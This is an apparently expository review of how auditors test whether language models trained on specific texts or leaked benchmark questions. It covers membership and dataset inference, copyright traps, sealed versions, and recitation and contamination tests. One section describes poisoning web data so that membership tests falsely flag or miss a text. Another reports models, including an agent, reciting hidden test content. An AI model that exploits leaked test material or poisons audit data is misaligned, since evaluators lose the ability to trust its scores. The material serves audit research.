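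GSM8K's school mathematics problems were far easier to detect than the other kinds of text. The better tests had an average AUC of 0.88 on them, compared with 0.57 on web pages about mathematics. Repetition doesn't seem to explain this, because a version with worked solutions reached 0.90 although its members occurred only 1.25 times on average. This is probably the most hopeful result so far for auditing benchmarks. It depends on having unseen problems from the same source, which an exam board might have but a library usually would not.

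### What one flagged document proves

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 documents, of which 100 are members. The test catches 3.8% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. It therefore flags about four members and nine non-members. In general, if π is the share of candidates that are members, the share of flagged documents that are members is

π × (share of members caught) / (π × (share of members caught) + (1 − π) × (false-positive rate))

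With π = 0.1, this is 0.0038 / (0.0038 + 0.009), or about 30%. An auditor who accused the developer over one flagged document would be wrong about 70% of the time.

The table gives the same calculation for other values of π and for better tests. The 8.8% is the best single-threshold result for the corrected reference ratio in the OLMo 2 re-run, and the 52% is the result for Stack Exchange posts with their own threshold.

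| Share of candidates that are members | Test catches 3.8% | Test catches 8.8% | Test catches 52% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 17% | 32% | 73% |
| 10% | 30% | 49% | 85% |
| 50% | 79% | 90% | 98% |

The auditor has to estimate π from other evidence, and a deposit archive can help. A page that was on the open web for years before the cutoff is more likely to have been in the training data than one behind a paywall. If that evidence raises the auditor's estimate from 10% to 50%, the same flag becomes much more convincing, but most of the auditor's confidence then comes from the archive rather than the test.

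When the test doesn't flag a document, the chance that the document is a member barely falls. With π = 0.1 and the weakest test in the table, it falls from 10% to 9.7%.

Taking only the highest scores doesn't solve the problem. In the study by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were members, but so were half the texts in the whole pool. If only one text in ten had been a member, about 22% of the texts above the same threshold would have been members.

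### Poisoned training data

Someone who can put text on the web may be able to deliberately mislead a membership test. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) describes an author who wants to sue a developer that never used the author's novel. The author plants passages online that don't count as copies of the novel but affect a model in much the same way. The developer trains on these passages, and the test then wrongly flags the novel. Someone can also make the test miss a text by replacing a copy of it with an altered version that still counts as a copy but affects the model less.

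The researchers tried both at once on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They defined a copy as any text that shares a run of seven tokens with the target. They used ten planted passages for each text they wanted the test to flag, and one altered copy for each text they wanted it to miss. The AUC of the reference-model test fell from 0.647 to 0.089, so the test usually ranked non-members above members.

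Mangaokar and colleagues also proved that accuracy and robustness trade off. If an attacker can find a planted passage that changes the score exactly as a real copy would, the test's advantage on clean data becomes an equal disadvantage on poisoned data. In their experiments, the most accurate test was often among the easiest to fool. Dataset inference, which pools the scores of many texts, also failed.

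The poisoning was tested only on fine-tuning data, so it is not clear how well it would work on a corpus of trillions of tokens. An archive search would be a poor defence, because the usual search for copies looks for shared 13-grams and would miss passages that don't share even seven consecutive tokens with the novel.

### When near-copies exist

Membership in a training corpus is harder to define than the design of these tests implies. Suppose a developer removes a novel from its corpus but keeps reviews that quote it, a fan site that retells each chapter and a pirated copy with scanning errors. By the strictest definition, the novel is not a member, because no text in the corpus is identical to it. A test may still flag the novel, and the novelist would probably consider that result correct.

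Mangaokar and colleagues compare looser definitions, which also count texts that share a run of words, differ by only a few edits or have a similar meaning. Each definition creates a new problem. A shared run of seven tokens can be a stock phrase, and a measure of meaning may treat two news reports of the same event as copies. The poisoning worked to some extent under all of these definitions.

An auditor should therefore choose a definition that fits the complaint before running the test. For a leaked exam question, a reworded copy that includes the answer matters as much as an exact copy. A publisher who claims that a developer copied a particular e-book needs evidence about that file, but a membership score can't distinguish that file from the paperback, a pirated scan or a long extract in a newspaper. A deposit archive can at least show which of these versions existed before the cutoff,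 and small differences between editions may give the auditor something more specific to test.

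## Testing whether a model was trained on a collection

A publisher or exam board usually suspects a developer of taking a whole series of texts. This helps the auditor, because membership scores that are too weak to show whether a model was trained on a single document can add up to stronger evidence over hundreds of them. *Excess Separability* calls this "a different and much easier statistical problem". The usual method, dataset inference, needs a comparison set of texts that the model was not trained on, and such texts are hard to find, even in a national library.

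### How dataset inference works

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted the method to language models. Suppose a novelist believes that a developer trained on several of their books. The novelist supplies a suspect set of passages from the published books and a comparison set of similar passages that the developer can't have seen, perhaps from unpublished drafts. The auditor then takes these steps:

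1. Split each set in half at random.
2. Run the first halves through the model and give every passage a row of membership scores, such as average loss, zlib score and Min-K%. Maini and colleagues used 52 scores, many of them overlapping.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts from these scores which set a passage came from. This gives the most weight to the scores that best separate the two sets.
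4. Apply the same weights to the second halves, so that every passage gets a single number.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the suspect passages look more like training data, on average, than the comparison passages.

The auditor has to test on the second halves because weights fitted to the first halves will always separate them slightly by luck. The auditor weights several scores because no single score works on every kind of text. Maini and colleagues needed scores that compare a passage with a slightly altered copy for ordinary web pages, but those scores were useless for another web corpus, where perplexity worked.

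The t-test gives a p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the model had not trained on the suspect texts and the sets differed only by luck. Maini and colleagues count a p-value below 0.1 as a detection, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05.

A rough calculation shows how weak scores add up. If the final score has an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, the two averages differ by about 0.178 standard deviations (assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread). With n passages in each set,

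t ≈ 0.178 × √(n/2)

With 100 passages t is 1.26 and the p-value is about 0.10. With 1,000 passages t is 3.97 and the p-value is about 0.00004.

Maini and colleagues tried the method on a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters and the 20 parts of its training corpus, the Pile. With 1,000 passages, it detected training on all 20 parts. It gave no false alarms when they compared two groups of held-out texts. For more than half of the parts, about 100 passages were enough.

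The method requires a comparison set that the model has not seen and that was drawn from the same source in the same way as the suspect set. The Pile meets both conditions because its makers held out a random sample. If the second condition fails, the test can give a false result that looks conclusive. A difference in style that separates the sets with an AUC of 0.55 also gives a p-value of 0.00004, and adding more passages makes the false result look stronger.

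### How often these tests are right

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested dataset inference and two alternatives on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, using collections about the size of a benchmark. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct.

The two alternatives are meant to work without an unseen comparison set. Post-hoc dataset inference creates an artificial one. The auditor trains a small language model to imitate the suspect texts and generate new endings for them, then checks whether membership scores help a classifier tell real endings from artificial ones better than it can from the words alone. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) introduced the method and tested it on 1,400 blog posts by one author and on the Pile.

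The other alternative, CoDeC, places one text from the collection before another and checks whether the model then predicts the second text better or worse. The added text usually improves predictions when the material is unfamiliar to the model. If it worsens them for more than 80% of the texts, CoDeC reports contamination.

| Method | Correct results | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | Mistakes other differences between the sets for training, and misses training on small sets |
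| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | The artificial endings are too easy to recognise |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Scores the used and unused parts of a collection alike |

An inconclusive CoDeC result counts as incorrect here.

Dataset inference gave 28 correct results out of 32 on the Pile. It did not detect training on Common Crawl pages at any of the four model sizes, perhaps because Zarzecki and colleagues used smaller models than Maini and colleagues did, and only four kinds of score.

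The results for OLMo 2 are more worrying. Its developers had trained it on the practice questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test questions as the comparison set. Dataset inference reported training on the practice questions of all three benchmarks for all three sizes of model, giving three correct detections and six false positives. Even the correct detections are weak evidence, since the method would probably have flagged the GSM8K questions if the models hadn't been trained on them. A benchmark's practice and test questions can differ in difficulty or in how people wrote them, even if they look interchangeable.

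The method also often missed data that models had trained on. It did not detect one set of medical exam questions in any of the seven medical models trained on it, and it detected another in only four of the seven. For a family of Polish models, it mostly missed the instruction data and wrongly flagged the alignment data.

Post-hoc dataset inference got 12 of 32 results right on the Pile, fewer than the 16 it would have got by always answering "not trained". With only 2,000 documents to learn from, the model imitating them wrote endings that a classifier could usually spot from the words alone (AUC of 0.79 to 0.90). When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a model trained on nearly all of each part of the Pile, the AUC fell to around 0.55 and the number of correct results rose to 23. The method may therefore suit a newspaper's complete archive better than a benchmark.

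CoDeC flagged every part of the Pile, including the held-out texts. It is more useful for rough comparisons, such as finding the one model in a group that scores unusually high on a benchmark.

Zarzecki and colleagues also tested three families of industry models, Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Gemma 3 was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on GSM8K, so the researchers infer that Google probably didn't train it on the practice questions. I find this comparison more convincing than any single flag, because the difference between practice and test questions is the same for every model. The comparison isn't proof, though, because the method often fails to detect training.

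### Negative results and closed models

A high p-value can mean that the developer left the collection out of the training data, or just that the test was too weak. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate test for showing that a model did not train on a collection. It compares how hard different documents are for two models, because the rankings tend to be similar if neither model has seen the documents. In one trial, two Pythia models' rankings of Wikipedia articles had a correlation of 0.84, which fell to 0.25 after one of the models had trained on the articles.

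The auditor starts with a reference model known not to have been trained on the collection. The auditor then trains a copy of it on the collection while also training the copy to imitate the suspect model. If the suspect model's ranking is closer to the original reference model's than to the copy's, this is evidence that the suspect model was never trained on the collection. The test can work with 100 documents.

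The reference model's training cutoff has to be earlier than the texts. An archive could help an auditor choose that model, but only if the auditor can also show that the texts weren't public before the cutoff.

These tests need token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes a method that needs only the model's output. The auditor trains the model further on part of the collection and measures how much its output changes on the rest. To do this with deposited texts, the auditor has to upload them to the developer's service. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes another method that needs only output, but it doesn't work if the developer trained on less than half of the collection. This seriously limits its use for web pages, because developers discard much of what they crawl.

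### The O'Reilly books

O'Reilly Media, which publishes technical books, puts part of each book online for free and sells the rest. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) used 34 of these books to test whether OpenAI had trained on the paywalled text. Tim O'Reilly, a co-author, founded O'Reilly Media.

The study used the DE-COP quiz, in which a model has to pick the real passage from four options, the other three being paraphrases. Each set of options appeared in all 24 possible orders. The study averaged the results for each book and compared books published before the model's cutoff with books published after it. An AUC well above 0.5 means the model recognised the older books better. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

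| Model | Paywalled text | Free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 (0.60 to 0.96) | 0.64 (0.36 to 0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 (0.28 to 0.83) | 0.55 (0.20 to 0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 (0.28 to 0.77) | 0.64 (0.39 to 0.86) |

Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly books, though they call the finding preliminary.

The design's main strength is that the free and paywalled passages come from the same books. If GPT-4o recognised older books only because technical writing had changed, both figures should be high. The gap between 0.82 for paywalled passages and 0.64 for free ones is therefore more informative than the 0.82 alone, but the intervals overlap so much that the gap could be due to chance. The GPT-4o test used 19 older books and only five newer ones, so one odd newer book affects a fifth of the comparisons. The free text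 is also more formulaic, with many phrases like "in this chapter", which may make it harder to memorise.

Rosenblat and colleagues use GPT-4o Mini to check whether changes in language over time could explain the result. It has the same cutoff as GPT-4o, so if they did, they should have affected both models. But GPT-4o Mini is much worse at the quiz, finding the real passage 57% of the time on books published after the cutoff, against 78% for GPT-4o. A weaker model may miss differences in language as well as traces of training.

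All the books were also in Library Genesis, a pirate collection, so the study can't show that OpenAI got past O'Reilly's paywall. It also shows that a paywall is weak evidence that a developer couldn't have collected a book.

A deposit library could provide several hundred books for such a study instead of a few dozen, which would narrow the intervals but not remove the difference in dates.

### Deposited texts as a comparison set

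The only texts in a deposit archive that a model certainly hasn't seen are those first published after its release. But their topics and wording are newer than those of the suspect texts, which is the usual problem with splitting texts by date.

An auditor could reduce this difference by comparing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain why this rarely works well. Stated cutoffs are unreliable, and the developer may have last crawled the source a year before the cutoff. The earlier texts would then be missing from the training data too, and the test would find nothing. Even a clear result applies only to texts from those few weeks. The approach works best for publications that hardly change from month to month.

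Print-only works seem safer as a comparison set of unseen text because a crawler can't fetch them, but local histories and small-press poetry are a poor match for bestselling novels. The library also has to scan them, and scanning errors make text harder for a model to predict, so clean e-books would look like training data by comparison. Scanning printed copies of the suspect books too would remove the difference caused by scanning errors.

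A developer may have had a book's text even if no e-book exists, because developers can scan printed books, as Anthropic did. A deposit library cannot know which of its printed books others have digitised.

E-books and web pages that readers can open only in the library would be the closest match to the suspect texts, since they come from the same publishers and years. But publishers sell the same e-books to anyone, and the web pages were usually open to everyone when the crawler fetched them.

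An auditor often has to choose between comparison texts that closely match the collection but may have been in the training corpus, and texts the model has not seen that match poorly. The first option is safer when the result may be used to accuse a developer, because a poor match can produce a false accusation, while having some comparison texts in the training corpus only makes real training harder to detect. If half of them were in the corpus, the average difference between the two sets would halve, and the auditor would need about four times as many texts to detect it.

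An auditor can check whether the two sets are well matched by running the whole test on an older model that can't have seen either. If the test shows a difference, the comparison set is unsuitable. If it doesn't, the set may be usable, although a newer model could be sensitive to differences that didn't affect the older one. Maini and colleagues did something similar with a single score, Min-K%. It separated old Wikipedia articles from post-2023 ones with an AUC of 0.7, even though the Pythia model they used had trained on neither.

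### Why random choice solves the problem

Zhang and colleagues argue that an ordinary membership test cannot prove a model was trained on a text, however well the comparison texts are chosen. To accuse a developer, an auditor has to know how often a model that had not trained on the text would give the same result. Testing the existing model on other texts does not measure that rate. Measuring it would require retraining the model without the text many times.

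In their extreme example, half of all the models a developer might have trained without a certain text would still give it a very low loss by chance, but none would do so for any other text. Estimating the test's false positive rate from the comparison texts would then give zero, even though the true rate for this text is 50%.

Their objection also applies to unpublished drafts, the comparison set that Maini and colleagues suggest for authors. A final version is usually more polished than a draft, so it may be easier for a model to predict. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every extract of the books from its training corpus, the model would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because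 the corpus would still contain many reviews, news stories and fan pages about Harry Potter.

The solution is to choose something at random before publication that nobody else will repeat. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article's web page. Later, the auditor ranks the published number among N equally likely numbers, including ones that the newspaper never used, by how well the model predicts them. If the model's training didn't depend on the choice, the chance that the published number is among the top k is at most

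k/N

At most k numbers can be in a model's top k, and the newspaper was no more likely to pick those than any others. If the auditor makes an accusation only when the published number is in the top 10 of 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%. This holds however the developer trained the model, so the auditor doesn't need a reference model or a comparison set of other texts.

Some texts already contain random strings, such as shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency addresses and the long codes that programmers use to identify files. An auditor can generate any number of alternatives in the same format and compare them with the original string. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* to detect training on parts of the Pile and Dolma without false positives.

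This test is one of the few sound options for pages an archive already holds, provided the pages contain such strings, which novels and exam papers rarely do. The same string may appear on many sites, so a positive result doesn't always identify the page the developer used.

### Copyright traps and watermarked versions

Mapmakers used to add invented streets to catch people who copied their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. They inserted made-up sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens into public-domain books, repeating a sequence up to 1,000 times in a single book.

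Even 100 copies left no detectable trace. With 1,000 copies of a 100-token sequence, the AUC reached 0.75. Strange sequences were easier to detect than predictable ones. But 1,000 copies total 100,000 tokens, about as much text as the average book in the experiment, so no publisher would print them. Meeus and colleagues suggest spreading a trap over a large collection, such as a newspaper's articles, or hiding it in the code of web pages.

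Software that removes duplicates from a training corpus might delete such traps by accident. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps designed to survive this, but a determined developer could still remove them.

Instead of adding something to a text, its owner can publish a randomly chosen rewrite of it. In *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025), a language model rewrites a text several times. Each version carries a watermark, which is a slight preference for certain words that depends on a secret key. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. If a model predicts the published versions better than the private ones across many texts, it probably trained on the published versions.

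They tested this by continuing to train a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion more tokens, which included rewritten questions from four benchmarks. Each question appeared once. The table compares the p-values with those of dataset inference, which used questions from the same benchmark that the model had not seen as its comparison set.

| Benchmark | Watermarked versions | Dataset inference |
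| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0003 | 0.53 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.0007 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.000007 | 0.71 |

The test also worked on rewritten versions without watermarks, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.02, so the watermark helps but is not essential. The private versions must come from the same process as the published one, because a simple classifier could usually tell human questions from rewritten ones, and models tend to score model-written text higher.

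Rastogi and colleagues argue that their method also answers the objection about publication, because all the versions mean the same thing. If people discuss the published version, that should raise the probability the model assigns to the private ones too. This seems right for discussion but not for direct quotation, which repeats the published wording.

The bigger doubt is whether the test would work on a much larger corpus. It became weaker as Rastogi and colleagues added other training text, although the decline had mostly levelled off by 6 billion tokens. A commercial corpus of 10 trillion tokens is about 1,500 times as large as theirs. Some writers would also refuse to let a model rewrite their work. When authors reviewed rewritten abstracts of 40 of their own papers, they accepted or preferred the new version for 28 and wanted changes to the other 12.

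### A proposal for sealed versions in a library

A deposit library could hold the unpublished versions, but this is only a proposal, and no library appears to do it. The closest precedent is Li and colleagues' system of invisible marks, in which a trusted organisation issues each publisher a set of marks and records them. The publisher uses one at random and keeps the others for comparison. A cryptographic commitment prevents anyone from changing the choice later.

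For an exam board, a library's scheme could work like this:

1. The board writes two versions of each question, with different wording and numbers, and would be equally happy to use either.
2. The library tosses a coin for each pair, and the board publishes the version that wins.
3. The library stores the other version offline. It adds a long random number to the text and publishes a fingerprint of the result, so that nobody can swap the version later or guess it from the fingerprint.
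4. When a new model comes out, the auditor gives both versions of each question a membership score and counts the pairs in which the published version scores higher.

Suppose the published version scores higher in 16 of 20 pairs. If the model's training didn't depend on the coin tosses, each pair had a one in two chance of going either way. The probability of 16 or more is

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.006

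The numbers in the brackets are the ways to get 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 out of 20. The calculation is valid even if all the questions are about chemistry and a model treats them alike, because the coin tosses are still independent. But an auditor who tests 20 models has roughly a one in nine chance of getting at least one result this strong by luck.

Twenty pairs may be too few to detect training. If training makes the published version score higher in 85% of pairs, the auditor has about an 83% chance of seeing 16 or more such pairs out of 20. If it does so in only 60% of pairs, that chance falls to 5%, and the auditor would need about 150 pairs for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

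A novelist is unlikely to write every book twice, but could let the library choose 20 small details, such as a house number or the time of a train. Reviewers and fans would seldom repeat these details, unlike the hero's name.

A positive result would show that the training corpus contained material derived from the published version, but not whether that material came from the exam board's own page or from a copy on a revision site.

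The library can test open-weight models on its own computers. But testing a closed model would reveal the sealed versions to its developer, so each such test would need a new batch of pairs.

Legal deposit covers only published works, so the library would need a separate agreement with each publisher. That could be an advantage in the UK, because the agreement could permit the computer analysis that deposit law restricts. But the scheme would work only for texts published after it began, which excludes anything today's models have already trained on.

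## Detecting leaked test questions from a model's behaviour

Sealed versions could protect future test questions, but today's benchmarks have none. Unlike an ordinary collection of books or web pages, a benchmark has a fixed order of questions and a reference answer to each one, and a model trained on the benchmark's file may reproduce both. Auditors look for four signs, listed here from strongest to weakest.

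| Sign of a leak | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The model writes out test questions that are not in its prompt | It can work out some questions from others in the prompt |
| The model gives the published order of the questions a higher probability than shuffled orders | The order is not arbitrary, for example because it runs from easy to hard |
| The model completes a question from its first half | The first half makes the rest predictable |
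| The model scores worse on new or altered versions | The new versions are harder |

### Reciting questions that are not in the prompt

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four public base models, the versions developers release before post-training, for recitation on 20 benchmarks. The models were Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base.

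Testers usually show a base model a few solved questions and then an unsolved one, and the testing software stops the model once it has answered. Qin and colleagues removed the stop, so each model kept writing until it reached a length limit. Any base model will then write more questions in the same format, but ERNIE often wrote the next questions in the test set, in order and with the correct answers. In one run on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the test set completely. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, it reproduced a typo from the original file ("examble").

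An item counts as a match only if the model writes the full question, all its options or the accompanying passage, and the reference answer. Capitals and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase or a different program that solves the same problem doesn't count. For seven of the 20 benchmarks, the table gives the share of the test set that each model recited.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
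| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
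| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The WinoGrande row can be explained without contamination. The sentences in this benchmark come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. One asks which of two surgeons got the easier cases, and the other replaces "easier" with "harder". A model that has one sentence in its prompt can write the other without having seen it. All four models produced about the same share, which fits this explanation. DROP, a reading test on which every model recited between 1.9% and 3.3%, may have a similar problem. It asks several questions about each passage, so a model can copy the passage from its prompt and add another obvious question.

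Nothing like this can explain ERNIE's results on HumanEval or OpenBookQA. Its training data almost certainly included those test sets, though a crawler may have collected them by accident.

The recited text can also help identify which copy leaked. HumanEval+ is a later benchmark with the same problems as HumanEval but some different reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% came with that version's solutions, so it probably learned the problems from a copy of the original HumanEval.

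Models that work as agents can also recite hidden test rules. Qin and colleagues tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks whose grading tests the agent can't see. For 34 of 66 tasks, when asked to list its instructions, the model included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. The older Kimi K3 did this for six. During normal work, K3.1 Pro did it in nine of 63 tasks and K3 in one. An automatic judge flagged these cases as possible leaks, but some may be good guesses. In one music task, for example, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, but similar ranges appear in harmony textbooks.

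### Counting recited questions as wrong

To estimate how much the scores depend on leaked questions, Qin and colleagues marked every recited question as wrong and left the total number of questions unchanged. They call the result an Anti-Hack score.

| Model | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
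| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. But the adjustment gives no credit for questions that the model could have answered anyway, so it can greatly overstate the effect of a leak. The published figures are detailed enough to calculate how ERNIE did on the questions it recited and on the rest:

| Benchmark | Score on recited questions | Score on the other questions |
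| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 86–87% |
| MMLU | 92% | 87% |
| GPQA | 76% | 50% |

The leak seems to have mattered most on GPQA. ERNIE scored 50% on the questions it didn't recite, close to the other three models' scores on the whole benchmark (48% to 51%), so the leak probably raised its overall GPQA score by about nine points, from 50% to 59%. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it didn't recite, yet the Anti-Hack score fell from 98.6 to 14.2.

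If ERNIE's accuracy on the recited questions had matched its accuracy on the others in every benchmark, its average would drop one point to about 84, and it would still rank first. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the other questions may have leaked as well. Qin and colleagues point out that training data may be contaminated even when no match is found. On MMLU, for example, the models could write only 256 tokens, enough for a few questions at most.

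The Anti-Hack score can therefore also understate a leak. ERNIE keeps a score of 78.66 on HumanEval+, although it could recite nearly all of the problems. If reciting a question without its answer also counts as a leak, ERNIE's overall average falls further, to 60.93. The Anti-Hack score can also slightly overstate a leak. WinoGrande lowers each model's score by about half a point, a third of DeepSeek's total loss, although Qin and colleagues say that matches on WinoGrande are not evidence of leakage.

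### Preferring the published order

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test whether a model has memorised the order of a benchmark's questions. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer it. The auditor joins the questions into one long text, measures the probability that the model gives it, and repeats this for m shuffled copies. The p-value is

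p = (number of shuffled copies at least as probable as the original + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of the 99 shuffled copies, p is 0.01. To get much smaller p-values without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues also split the benchmark into about 50 blocks. In each block, they compare the published order's log-probability with the average for the shuffled orders, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

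Researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. Their statistical test did not detect sets that appeared once in the training data (p-values from 0.16 to 0.48). Detection became reliable at around four copies, and with ten or more, every p-value was below one in ten billion.

The method needs token probabilities, and its guarantee against false accusations holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. This condition can easily fail. For 14 of the 57 tests in MMLU, the method flagged a model that could not have trained on MMLU, either GPT-2, which is older than the benchmark, or BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers. Exam papers often run from easy to hard, so they would be a poor choice for this method. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark makers to shuffle their questions before publication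 and to state that they have done so.

Tests of five public models on eight benchmarks found little sign of leaks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a school science test, which is borderline given the number of model and benchmark combinations tested.

*Excess Separability* points out that the order test detects only a benchmark that leaked as a file. It misses questions that appeared in the training data individually, in a different layout or reworded. A model that learned the invented chemistry question from the exam board's own page would not assign a higher probability to the benchmark's order. A positive result is therefore fairly specific evidence of a copied benchmark.

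### Completing half a question

An auditor can also give a model the first half of a test question and check whether it writes the second half word for word. This doesn't require token probabilities, so it works on commercial chatbots, but it is weaker evidence than recitation because the prompt already contains part of the answer. For example, most models given "A shop sells pens for £2 and notebooks for £3. Anna buys four pens and" will continue with a number of notebooks and ask for the total, even if they have never seen the question.

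Unusual names and numbers make a match more convincing. Testing the model on unseen questions would show how often it correctly guesses the rest of a question.

A model's failure to complete a test question is only weak evidence that it never saw the question. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model that has memorised a question can still fail such a test by not following the instructions.

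### Scoring worse on new or altered versions

A model that memorised a benchmark should score lower when someone rewords the questions or changes the numbers. An uncontaminated model will also score lower if the changes make the questions harder. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found that uncontaminated models scored about 21 percentage points lower on a reworded version of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a description. That drop was as large as the one for models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test.

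Xiao and Cheng measure how much a suspect model's score drops when test questions are reworded, then subtract a clean model's drop. The corrected drop averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the original test questions and was close to zero for two models trained only on the benchmarks' practice questions. The comparison missed models trained on the reworded questions, which scored higher on those than on the originals. Testing with newly written questions revealed these models, with a gap of 33 points.

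Qin and colleagues also repeated an experiment called MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Without a model known to be uncontaminated for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of these drops came from the changes making the tasks harder. A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark's style without using its questions, and such a model would do worse on altered tasks too.

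### How much a leak raises a score

The most direct way to measure the effect of a leak is to train a model on the test questions deliberately. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made almost no difference, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to their maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to nearly zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics.

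The 100-copy threshold should not be applied to commercial models. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters and trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of its training text. Larger models memorise more easily, but their training data also dilutes a leak much more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh text weakened the effect.

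A written solution is harder to recite than a multiple-choice answer because one wrong token can spoil the rest. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 0.99, it recites a 100-token solution without error 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, makes such errors more likely. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, lightly contaminated models lost about half their score, while the score of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40. An unusually steep fall could therefore be another sign of memorisation, although nobody has shown that this test works on large models.

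*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 new programming tasks to measure the effect on larger models. Each task offers four values, and the correct one depends on a private fact that the model can't work out. Singh trained two add-ons for each model and type of task, giving each add-on the facts for a different half of the tasks. For each task, therefore, only one of the two versions of the model had learned the fact.

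| Model | Database tasks | Python tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | +3.2 points | +7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.7 points | +4.3 points |

The gains persisted when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) or changed their structure (2.8 to 5.6 points). In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, the gains disappeared after rewording, probably because the models had memorised whole solutions, while Singh's models needed only one fact that stayed the same in every version. Comparing scores on original and reworded questions can therefore miss part of a leak.

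Exposure did not guarantee a correct answer, either. Singh's models were exposed to each fact 64 times but still got at least 64% of the answers wrong. The exact gains can't be used to predict those in commercial models, because Singh ran the add-ons at less than half strength.

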